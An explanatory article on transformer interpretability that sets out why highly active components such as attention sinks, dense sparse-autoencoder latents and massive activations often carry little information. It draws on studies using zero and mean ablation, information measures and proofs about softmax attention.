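# Why the most frequently active components of a neural network are often not the most meaningful

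## What do activity, importance and meaning measure in a neural network?

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many small arithmetic units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, using examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text, and almost all of them use a design called the transformer. Nobody writes a trained network's computation by hand, so anyone who wants to understand it has to take measurements on the network.

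Activity is the easiest thing to measure, because it only requires running text through the model and recording which parts respond. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks compute their outputs, do this to find parts worth explaining. Engineers who prune networks (delete parts to make a model smaller and cheaper to run) do it to find parts they can remove. Both practices assume that a part matters if it responds often or strongly. In transformers, this assumption sometimes fails. A few parts are active on nearly every input, or produce values a thousand times larger than those around them, but reveal very little about what the text means. High activity doesn't show that a part is unimportant or meaningless either, since the model can't do without some of these parts, and some constantly active parts do carry information.

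Here, a component is any part of a network that we can measure and remove, from a single number to a whole layer.

### The parts of a transformer

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use as a test bed, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Many models also start every text with a BOS ("beginning of sequence") token, which has no content of its own. The model looks up a vector for each token, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, and revises it layer by layer. It then uses the final vector at each position to predict the next token.

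All the revising is addition. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back in, so that at any depth

vector = original token vector + everything that earlier layers have added.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds to it stays there for all later layers unless one of them adds the negative. Because the residual stream is a sum, each component's contribution is a specific vector that one can subtract from it.

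Attention heads move information from one token to another. From the residual stream at each token, a head computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of every token so far (multiply entry by entry, then add), which gives one score per token. After a rescaling of the scores, a function named softmax turns them into weights:

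weight of token i = exp(score of i) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens so far.

The head computes a weighted average of the values, and another matrix maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. The weights are positive and sum to one, so their total stays the same even when none of the values is useful. Each layer runs many heads in parallel and adds their outputs together.

A feed-forward layer works on each token separately. One matrix widens the token's vector, a non-linear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix shrinks the vector back. The entries of the wide middle vector are the neurons. Some models replace the feed-forward layer with several alternatives, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token.

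Before any of these parts takes its input, a normalisation step rescales the vector. In the Llama family of models, whose architecture Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out in detail, the step is

RMSNorm(h) = √d × h ÷ ‖h‖,

where d is the number of entries in h and ‖h‖ is its length. The overall length drops out and only the proportions between the entries survive. One enormous entry therefore shrinks all the others, whatever they hold, and a component can change what later layers compute merely by changing the length of the vector.

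### Sparse autoencoders

Single neurons make awkward units of study, because a neuron can respond to several things that have no obvious connection. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe how this pushed researchers towards other units. The most common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. In the basic version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the SAE takes an activation vector x and computes

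z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b.

E and D are matrices, b and c are offset vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector z is much longer than x; the largest SAE that Gao and colleagues trained, on GPT-4, had 16 million entries. Each entry is a latent (many papers say "feature"), and each column of D is the direction that one latent contributes to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

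‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of z).

The squared distance keeps the reconstruction close to the original, while the penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given token. The researcher chooses the penalty's weight, λ. The TopK variant, which Gao and colleagues prefer, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents. The JumpReLU variant learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when it falls below that threshold.

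*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) cites an SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, of which about 65 are active on each token, so the average latent fires on about 0.26% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent dense when it fires on more than 10% of tokens, a threshold about forty times that average.

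### Four properties that people run together

When someone describes a component as active or important, they may have any of four quantities in mind.

Activation frequency is the share of tokens on which a component is active (for an expert, the share of tokens that the router sends to it). This is fairly clear for an SAE latent, which is either zero or nonzero. Many modern neurons use smooth activation functions that almost never output exactly zero, so their frequency depends on the threshold chosen for counting them as active. An attention head produces some output on every token, so its frequency is 100% by construction, and it is more useful to ask whether that output is negligible.

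Size is the length of the vector that a component adds to the residual stream, or the magnitude of a single entry. A latent can fire only once in ten thousand tokens but have a very large activation when it does.

Necessity is how much worse the model does without the component. Barez and colleagues write it as

necessity = 1 − (performance without the component ÷ performance of the intact model),

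so if removal takes accuracy from 80% to 60%, the necessity is 0.25. "Without" needs some care, because, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, no particular output of a transformer component stands for absence, and the experimenter has to put some value in its place. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over many inputs.

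Information is how much a component's state narrows down what the input was. The standard measure is mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the input before seeing the state minus the uncertainty that remains after.

The information in a component's activations is not a reliable guide to whether the model needs them, and the reverse is also true. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer, which takes small image patches as its tokens, to count black shapes on a grid. They measured the information in the patches with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to recover the count from the activations. They then tested what the model used by copying activations from an image with one count into the run on an image with another. In the final layers, the probes recovered the count from a patch with a shape on it more than 90%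 of the time, yet copying those activations did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse on such patches, but copying their activations could change the answer from one to two or from two to one. The study covers one small model on artificial images, so it is weak evidence of how common such mismatches are.

Language models show a different mismatch, in which components are necessary for a task but not very specific to it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) took five language models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and exam questions, and scored every attention head and feed-forward layer by its estimated effect on each task. They then zero-ablated the top-scoring set for one task at a time. Under one of their two scoring methods, removing a task's own set lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7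 percentage points more than removing another task's set. Under the other method, the gap was 5.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the sets for all six tasks. One was an attention head that put 7.9 times as much attention on the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token as on the body of the prompt. Li and Subramani removed components in groups, so the result does not show that this head is necessary by itself, but a head that attends mainly to a token with no content is an unlikely place to find addition.

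### The constant part and the varying part

One can split the output of any component, on any input x, into two pieces:

output(x) = average output + (output(x) − average output).

A component's output carries information about the input only in how it varies around its average, because the average is the same for every input. A component that gave the same nonzero output on every token would always be active, perhaps with a very large output, but would carry no information about the input.

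A component whose output barely varies could still be necessary. Suppose a component adds 10.1 to some entry of the residual stream on half of all tokens and 9.9 on the other half. The constant part is 10 and the varying part is plus or minus 0.1. All later layers were trained with that 10 present, and they may go badly wrong without it. Zero ablation removes the 10, while mean ablation keeps it. Both destroy the same one bit of information (which half the token belongs to), because both replace the output with a fixed value. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), an early study of ablation in image networks, already described removal as fixing a value so that it no longer depends on the input. So if zero ablation does more damage than mean ablation, the extra damage comes from the missing constant.

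*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) provides some evidence for this reading. It studied grammar in language models using both zero and mean ablation. In the Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose mean activations are very close to zero, the accuracy losses under the two ablations had correlations of 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, whose mean activations are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. This is the expected pattern, but too few models had a low correlation to rely heavily on the comparison.

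The varying part of an activation can be small and still informative, because a swing of 0.1 between two equally common values carries the same one bit as a swing of 100, provided that later layers can detect it. Whether a part counts as constant also depends on the collection of inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean ablation deletes what varies across the collection and preserves what does not. A latent that fires on English text is constant over a collection of English novels, so it would look uninformative there, but it becomes informative if the collection also includes French and Chinese books.

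### An example in bits

How much can a component reveal just by being on or off? If it fires on a share p of tokens, the average information in its on/off state, in bits per token, is the binary entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

In a network without randomness, the input determines the on/off state, so this entropy equals the mutual information between the state and the input. It is also an upper limit on how much information the state can give about any property of the input, such as its topic or language. Observing a state with probability p gives −log₂ p bits of information, so rarer states give more.

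| Share of tokens on which the unit fires | Average bits per token | Bits when it fires | Bits when it is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | (never silent) |
| 98% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 5.64 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.64 | 0.01 |

The unit that fires on 98% of tokens conveys little information, only 0.14 bits per token on average. The 1% unit conveys even less, 0.08 bits, because it is silent on 99% of tokens and its silence conveys almost no information. But when the 1% unit fires, it conveys 6.6 bits, enough to narrow a hundred equally likely possibilities down to one. The 98% unit is most informative when it doesn't fire. Researchers usually interpret a unit by collecting the inputs on which it fires most strongly, which for the 98% unit are tokens on which its state is least informative.

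The unit active on 30% of tokens is dense by the 10% criterion, yet its on/off state carries about eleven times as much information per token as that of the unit active on 1%. A high frequency alone therefore doesn't make a unit's on/off state uninformative, but near-constant activity does.

A component is not more meaningful just because it is rarely active. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different sparsity on images of handwritten digits and compared those with equal reconstruction error. The sparsest SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits copied from the dataset, while the densest had latents that looked like small fragments and were hard to interpret. The SAE that needed the fewest bits to describe the data had intermediate sparsity, and its latents resembled pen strokes.

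The table does not account for how strongly a unit is on or for dependence between neighbouring tokens. The first omission can make its figures too low, because a unit that is almost always on may still vary in strength, and that variation can carry far more than 0.14 bits. The second can make them too high. If a unit fires on 30% of tokens because it stays on throughout every French document, its state is predictable after the first few tokens of a document, and it carries well below 0.88 bits per token.

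### Bookkeeping components

A bookkeeping component keeps the computation in order but carries little information about the content of the input. It might absorb a head's unneeded attention, supply a constant offset, or keep track of position or scale. Elhage and colleagues reported hints of such components in 2021. Some neurons and heads appeared to do "memory management", clearing space in the residual stream by writing the negative of what was already there. They added that these components might delete information only under certain conditions, in which case the deletion would depend on the content.

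Meaning describes what a component does, which an ablation score alone can't establish. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (the operation it performs). A large drop in performance under ablation shows relevance but doesn't identify the role, because ablating either a bookkeeping component or one that carries meaning can cause such a drop.

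Even when a latent's role is known, the boundary between bookkeeping and meaning is blurred. Sun and colleagues found that some dense latents in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, track how far the current token is from the start of the text. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the exact position gives up to 10 bits of information about the input but none about its subject, so it seems fair to call such a latent bookkeeping. Other latents in the same model track the distance from the start of the paragraph. These did not respond when the researchers inserted extra line breaks for formatting. This suggests that they track where a paragraph really ends, which depends on what the text means.

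A pair of latents near the end of the same model is even harder to classify. Their activity tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token, which depends on the text. But they act on that uncertainty largely through the normalisation step, and adjusting a scale sounds like bookkeeping.

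## Why do attention heads send most of their attention to a token with little content?

In most language models, one token, usually the first, gets far more attention than the rest. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, almost 80% of the attention on a typical prompt goes to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, a marker with no content. A token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its content is called an attention sink, and a head that sends most of its attention to one is a sink head. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, also lists sinks on separator tokens in BERT, an older text model, and on plain background patches in vision transformers. A large attention weight therefore doesn't show that a token's content is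 important.

### Weights that must sum to one

The usual explanation starts with softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to copy. For example, a head that copies information from nouns to the pronouns that refer to them has nothing useful to copy when the current token isn't a pronoun. Giving every token a low score doesn't reduce the total weight, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If 100 tokens all score 0, each gets 1% of the weight, and the same happens if they all score −50. In both cases, the head adds the average of 100 irrelevant values to the residual stream.

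Suppose instead that the first token scores 8 and the other 99 score 0. Since exp(8) ≈ 2,981 and exp(0) = 1,

weight of the first token = 2,981 ÷ (2,981 + 99) ≈ 0.97.

The other 99 tokens share the remaining 3%, about 0.03% each. The size of the output also depends on the values. If the first token's value has length 0.1 and the others have length 1, the output's length is at most 0.97 × 0.1 + 0.03 × 1 ≈ 0.13. The head still runs but adds almost nothing, which is called a no-op. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that the first token's values in Llama 3 8B are also much shorter than those of other tokens.

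The score a sink needs grows slowly with the length of the text. In a text of 10,000 tokens, a score of 8 would give the sink only 23% of the weight, and it would need a score of about 12.6 to get back to 97%.

### What happens when the sink disappears

Researchers had noticed the pattern by 2019, under names such as "null attention". Xiao, Tian and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They wanted language models to run on text of unlimited length. A model stores the keys and values of past tokens in a cache to avoid recomputing them, and the cache grows with the text. To limit its size, they tried keeping only the most recent tokens, but perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose sharply as soon as the text outgrew the cache and the first tokens dropped out. Keeping the first four tokens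 alongside the latest 1,020 brought perplexity back to about its original level. With this fix, models can process more than 4 million tokens, according to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*.

Replacing the original four tokens with four line breaks worked about as well, so the model needed tokens in those positions, but their content mattered little. The numerical example suggests why removing them does harm. Deleting the sink removes 2,981 from the sum and leaves 99, so the weight of every other token rises about 31-fold, from 0.03% to 1%. A head that was adding almost nothing now adds an average of irrelevant values, and many heads do this at once.

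This shows that a trained model can depend on its sink, but not that every model needs one. Barbero and colleagues trained small models, which depended on the BOS token only if it had always come first in training. Removing it from such a model at test time cut the share of heads with a sink from 91% to almost zero and raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56 (perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900). When no BOS token had a fixed place in training, the sink formed on whatever token came first, and the loss was 2.70.

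### When sinks form, and why they resemble biases

Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink on the first token if it sends more than 30% of its attention there, averaged over the tokens of a text. By this measure, 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B have a sink on ordinary text. On a random string of tokens 91% still do, so most of these sinks don't depend on the text making sense.

The researchers then trained a series of models with about 60 million parameters each, not counting the vocabulary matrices. Sinks were absent at first and appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000. They appeared later and were weaker when the learning rate was low, and they disappeared when the researchers cut the amount of training text far enough. So training produces sinks once it has gone reasonably well. Their position depends on the data. When the first token of every training sequence was random,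 the sink stayed on the first token and grew stronger, but when the first two tokens were random, it moved to the second. When the researchers put one fixed token in the second or third position of every sequence, the sink moved to that token.

Gu and colleagues argue that the sink acts as a key bias, a learned constant that doesn't depend on the input. The first token's key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, so it gets a high score almost everywhere. Its value vector is short, so it adds little to the output. To test this, they gave each head an extra slot with a learned key and a value fixed at zero. The share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from 18% to zero, and 73% of heads had one on the extra slot instead. The model predicted text as well as before.

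They then replaced the slot's zero value with a fixed vector, using a longer one in each new model. At a length of 20, only 1.5% of heads had a sink on the slot, while 26% again had one on the first token. This is good evidence that the heads use the sink to add nothing, since few had a sink on the slot when using it meant adding something.

A learned sink doesn't always fully replace the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) added one to its model, and it absorbed most of the spare attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others.

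Normalisation, the step that makes the attention weights sum to one, also seems to contribute to sinks. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, and only 0.4% of heads had sinks. When they kept the sigmoid but divided the weights by their sum, 30% of heads had sinks. At one billion parameters, the model without normalisation had sinks in 2.5% of heads, compared with 45% for softmax, and a slightly higher loss (3.10 against 3.07).

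### A task that makes a sink unavoidable

Ran-Milo (2026) proved in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that, for at least one task, a softmax model could not learn to do without a sink even if training went differently.

Each text in this task starts with a BOS token and contains one trigger token at a random position, and the rest are ordinary tokens. Three entries of each token's vector indicate its kind. The remaining entries hold random content, except in the BOS token, where they are zero. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far, including the trigger but not BOS. Everywhere else it must output zero. Ran-Milo designed the task to imitate real heads that fetch information when a particular cue appears and otherwise stay idle.

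Theorem 1 shows that a model with a single softmax attention layer must have an almost perfect sink if its worst-case error on the task is close to zero. The theorem holds the text length, vector size and content distribution fixed. For any small positive ε and δ, there is then an error level η such that any model with worst-case error at most η will, with probability at least 1 − δ, put at least 1 − ε of its weight on the BOS token at every non-trigger position.

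The proof turns on a conflict between the task's two demands. A single matrix, V, determines what each token contributes to the output, so that

output = sum of (weight on token × V × token's vector).

Without a sink, the head could output zero only if the value matrix V erased the ordinary tokens, but V has to preserve them so that the head can output their average at the trigger.

The proof is by contradiction. The BOS token can attend only to itself, and the correct output there is zero, so V must map the BOS vector to nearly zero. Now suppose that at some non-trigger position the model puts a fixed share of its weight, say 10%, on ordinary tokens. The model must also give the correct output for a text with only BOS and one ordinary token x before the trigger. At x, there is no other ordinary token to cancel Vx, so the weight on x times Vx must be close to zero. Adding tokens to a text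 can only lower the softmax weight on x, so the product stays close to zero in longer texts. Any ordinary token that keeps a substantial weight must therefore have a Vx close to zero.

If that happens for a fixed share of possible tokens, two of them, z and z′, must differ in just one content entry. When each is placed in turn between BOS and the trigger, the correct outputs at the trigger differ by ½(z − z′). But V has erased BOS, z and z′, so in both cases the model can output only a multiple of Vt, where t is the trigger's vector, and all such multiples lie on one line. Ran-Milo shows that one can choose the differing entry so that the difference between the correct outputs is not parallel to that line, which means the model must get at least one of them wrong.

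Theorem 2 extends the result to several layers, but its guarantee is much weaker. When the trigger is the third token or later, at least one layer must have a near-total sink on BOS for at least one non-trigger token, so many heads and positions could still be free of sinks.

Without softmax, the difficulty disappears. Theorem 3 gives an explicit solution with ReLU attention, which applies ReLU to each score and then divides by the number of tokens so far, not counting BOS. Set the score that token i gives to token k to

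score = (1 if i is the trigger, otherwise 0) × (1 if k is not BOS, otherwise 0).

At a non-trigger token, every score is zero, so the weights and the output are zero too. At the trigger, every token except BOS scores 1, and dividing by the number of those tokens gives exactly the required average. BOS never receives any weight. Ran-Milo also trained models of both kinds on texts of 16 tokens. At non-trigger tokens, the one-layer softmax models put nearly all their weight on BOS, while the ReLU models put almost none there and did the task about as well. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, some heads formed sinks and others didn't, as one would expect from Theorem 2.

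It is unclear how far this result applies to real language models. The task is synthetic and requires an output of almost exactly zero, whereas a real head could perhaps add something small and harmless. The theorems cover only attention layers, without feed-forward layers or residual connections, though the larger trained models did have residual connections. The result is also limited to softmax attention and other kinds of attention in which the total weight can't fall below some positive amount and adding a token never raises the weight on another.

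The proof also does not show that softmax is the only possible cause of a sink. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a first-token sink that grew stronger with depth in Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries a running state from token to token instead of using softmax attention. Earlier work had suggested that state-space models have no sinks, so whether they do remains an open question.

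### Why so many heads are idle

The softmax argument explains where an idle head puts its weight, but not why so many heads are idle on a typical token, or why this is more common in some large models than in small ones. Barbero and colleagues propose that idle heads prevent over-mixing. Attention replaces a token's information with averages over other tokens, and when this happens too often, the vectors of different tokens become hard to tell apart.

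They measure mixing by how much a small change to one token, i, alters the final vector of a later token, j. For a model with L layers, they derive the bound

sensitivity of j to i ≤ C^L × sum over all paths from i to j of the product of the weights along the path.

C is the largest factor by which any layer can amplify a change, and a path is a chain of tokens through which the change can travel, one step per layer. The weights are attention weights summed over heads, plus an extra term for a token's connection to itself. When a head sends 97% of its attention to a sink, every other connection through that head has a small weight, and a path with several of these low-weight steps contributes very little.

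The theory predicts stronger sinks in deeper models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on sequences of different lengths, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on 128-token sequences had almost no sinks, and sinks became much more common as the length grew. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that send more than 80% of their attention to the BOS token was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. But three models from one family are weak evidence for a trend. Gu and colleagues examined five families with a looser threshold of 30% and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia.

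In a more direct test, the researchers changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The change spread much further when they had removed the BOS token. The theory predicts this, but removing a token that a model has learned to rely on may also disrupt much else, as the researchers found with their own small models.

The over-mixing theory gives a reason for keeping many heads idle, and the softmax argument explains why an idle softmax head needs a sink, so the two fit together fairly well. The sigmoid models of Gu and colleagues support both ideas, because they had almost no sinks and still predicted text about as well as softmax models. Without normalisation, a head can limit mixing by giving every token a small weight.

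### Why the first token

The mechanism that gives the first token its high score differs between models. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces it in the smallest GPT-2. Every query in that model includes a learned constant, the query bias, so part of each token's score is the same whichever later token computes it. This shared part is very large for the first position. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, and the first feed-forward layer turns the vector for position 1 into a few enormous values, known as massive activations. The key matrices then convert those values into keys that align with the query bias.

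The researchers disrupted one part at a time on 300 samples of prose, mathematics and code, and measured the average attention on the first position in layers 4 to 11:

| Change to GPT-2 | Attention on the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
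| Set the first token's own vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns that read the largest values | 0.367 |
| Zero three random columns of the key matrices | 0.563 |

The sink here depended almost entirely on the first token's position and not at all on its identity. But the mechanism can't be universal, because each of its parts is missing from some other model that still has sinks. Many models have no query bias. Gu and colleagues trained a model that receives no explicit information about position, and 20% of its heads still had a sink on the first token. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different architectures produce sinks through different mechanisms. This makes it more likely that sinks serve a purpose, though they could also be a shared side effect of training.

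Two studies from 2026 look for a cause that more models share. Both start from the fact that the first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so its attention output is always its own value, while every later token gets an average. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* that averaging reduces variance (the average of n independent numbers has 1/n of the variance of one), which makes the first token an outlier. In Llama 2 7B, a feed-forward layer amplifies this difference into massive activations, and the sink appears in the next layer. When the researchers stopped a token in the middle of a text from attending to its predecessors, it also became a sink. Pushing a token's attention output further from the average had the same effect, but just multiplying the output by the same factor did not, which suggests that the output's length alone doesn't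 create a sink.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, ran a similar test on five models by making the 16th token attend only to itself. The share of heads with a sink on that token rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama 2 7B, 74% in Llama 3.2 3B, 51% in Qwen2 7B and 47% in Pythia 1B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B. By contrast, changing the position information in the first token's key had little effect in most of the models. They argue that a sink forms on a token whose attention output is one token's value rather than a mix of several.

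This would also explain why Gu and colleagues found that sinks disappear from Llama and Mistral models when the text is a single repeated token. Averaging identical values gives the same value, so every token gets the same attention output as the first and none stands out.

In some models, a token's identity matters as well as its position. When Kiya and colleagues swapped the BOS token with the 16th token in Llama 2 7B, 76% of heads had a sink at BOS's new position, while 92% still had one at position 1. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), an end-of-text token inserted into a passage became the strongest sink in 88–95% of tests on standard models, but a sink formed at the first position in passages without that token.

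In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found that the way token vectors spread across directions changes about two to three layers before a sink appears. Editing that spread weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model. The effects were small, but the difference in direction is another reason to doubt that sinks form the same way in all models.

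### Sinks that form in the middle layers

Explanations based on the first position don't obviously cover sinks that arise much later in the text. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models long worked solutions to mathematics problems and found tokens that become sinks only partway through the network. In DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 looked ordinary up to layer 22. That layer's feed-forward network then turned their vectors to nearly the same direction as the BOS token's and made them many times longer. In later layers, these tokens received attention, though less than BOS did.

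These secondary sinks last for 2 to 22 layers, and those with longer vectors last longer and attract more attention. They usually fall on tokens with little meaning. They appear at the depth where the BOS sink is weakest, so they may compensate for its weakness. Wong and colleagues list them in six of the eleven model families they tested, all six from Alibaba's Qwen line, and the sinks were more prominent in the versions with extra training on mathematics. The study doesn't establish whether secondary sinks help the model reason or whether its answers would change without them.

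### Whether a sink can carry information

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two interpretations of the attention sink in the literature. One is that the sink is an empty position that receives spare attention, and the other is that the model uses it to store information for later.

The second reading can't be right for a BOS token that always comes first in an ordinary language model. The token attends only to itself, so its vector at each layer is the same for every text and carries no information about what follows. The amount of attention that a head sends to it does vary, and can indicate whether the head has found something relevant elsewhere. Secondary sinks come after other tokens, so they could store information about those tokens. Wong and colleagues identified these sinks by a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the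 BOS vector. This threshold leaves room for content, because even a vector at exactly 0.95 has a component perpendicular to the BOS vector that is about 31% of its length.

In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) tried to make the empty position useful. While the model reads the prompt, their method lets the BOS token attend to the whole prompt, including the tokens after it, at one chosen layer. All other tokens and layers work as usual, and the model is not retrained. The BOS token then holds a summary of the prompt, which later tokens can read through the attention they already send there.

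The researchers tested four models that accept images and text, asking them to reason step by step. The change raised average accuracy over four benchmarks by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points, which is about the size of the reported standard deviations. One of the four models did slightly worse on a test for objects that aren't in the image. Zhu and colleagues also note that an earlier method, OutRo, gained very little on video and audio questions from relaxing the same rule by itself.

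The experiment shows that later tokens can read information placed in a sink, but not that unmodified models store any there. Once the BOS token carried a summary, heads attended less to it and more to the prompt's tokens. Gu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave their extra slot a longer value vector. A position is useful for spare attention only as long as attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output.

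## What do the largest activations in a language model do?

The attention sink in GPT-2 depends on a few very large values that the first feed-forward layer writes at position 1, and most other language models contain similar values. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, named them massive activations and loosely defined one as a value in the residual stream whose magnitude is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2.

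Massive activations mostly act as a constant. The model produces nearly the same few numbers for every text, and later layers use them to form attention sinks. Many models stop working when researchers remove this constant, but others are barely affected.

### Where they appear

Llama 2 7B's residual-stream vector has 4,096 entries, called channels, and its massive activations always fall in channels 1415 and 2533. They occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, so a text has at most four of them. Llama 2 13B also has them in two channels, but only at the first token. Mixtral, Falcon 40B and several other models have them at more punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

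Some models don't fit this pattern. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) found that Mistral 7B had massive activations at the first full stop and none at the first token, unless the text began with a BOS token. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) found them at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" in Falcon 7B and two Gemma 3 models.

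In Llama 2 13B, massive activations are "always active" only in the sense that every text produces them, in the same two channels. Within a text of 4,096 tokens, only one token has them (0.02%). A researcher who ranked channels by their largest value would put these two at the top, but could miss them entirely by ranking channels by how often they are unusually large.

This also separates massive activations from outlier features, which engineers had found when compressing language models. An outlier feature is a whole channel with large values at many tokens. The usual criterion is a magnitude above 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the tokens. Using roughly this criterion, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, and none of these channels had massive activations.

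### Replacing four numbers

To test whether the model needs these values, Sun, Chen and colleagues set all four to zero in Llama 2 7B at layer 2, where they first appear, and let the rest of the model run as usual. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and reading fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Random guessing would score about 40%, since three of the tests have two options per question and the other two mostly have four.

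The researchers then set the same values to their averages over 100 texts. Perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. The results were similar for Llama 2 13B, where setting the values to zero raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729 and setting them to their averages left it at 4.88.

Mean ablation keeps the constant part of a value, while zero ablation removes it. These results therefore show that the model depends on the constant, even though it carries no information about the text.

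As a control, the researchers zeroed the same number of median-sized values, and performance didn't drop. This comparison is weak because the median-sized values are about 0.2, while the largest activations are in the thousands, and perhaps any disturbance that large would break the model. The mean ablation is better evidence that the largest activations work as a constant, because it changes the same four numbers and leaves the model intact.

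Mean ablation does preserve information about which tokens have massive activations. In Llama 2 13B, this is always the first token, so the location gives no information about the text. In Llama 2 7B, the second pair of massive activations occurs at the first full stop or line break. That location depends on the text but gives almost no information about its subject.

### The same test on other models

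Sun, Chen and colleagues ran this test on only two language models, both from the Llama 2 family. Owen and colleagues repeated it on 18 models, 17 of which had massive activations. The table gives perplexity for eight of them on Wikipedia text that starts with a BOS token.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
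| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

A model that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 32,000 would have a perplexity of 32,000. Mistral's perplexity of 26 million is far worse, so the damaged model must have given high probability to wrong tokens.

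Replacing the largest activations with their averages did almost no harm in any model. Perplexity rose most in Gemma 3 models without a BOS token, in one case from 8.47 to 9.00. This supports the finding that the exact values don't matter. But the finding that the constant is indispensable doesn't hold for every model, because zeroing it did very little harm to Phi-4 and none to OPT.

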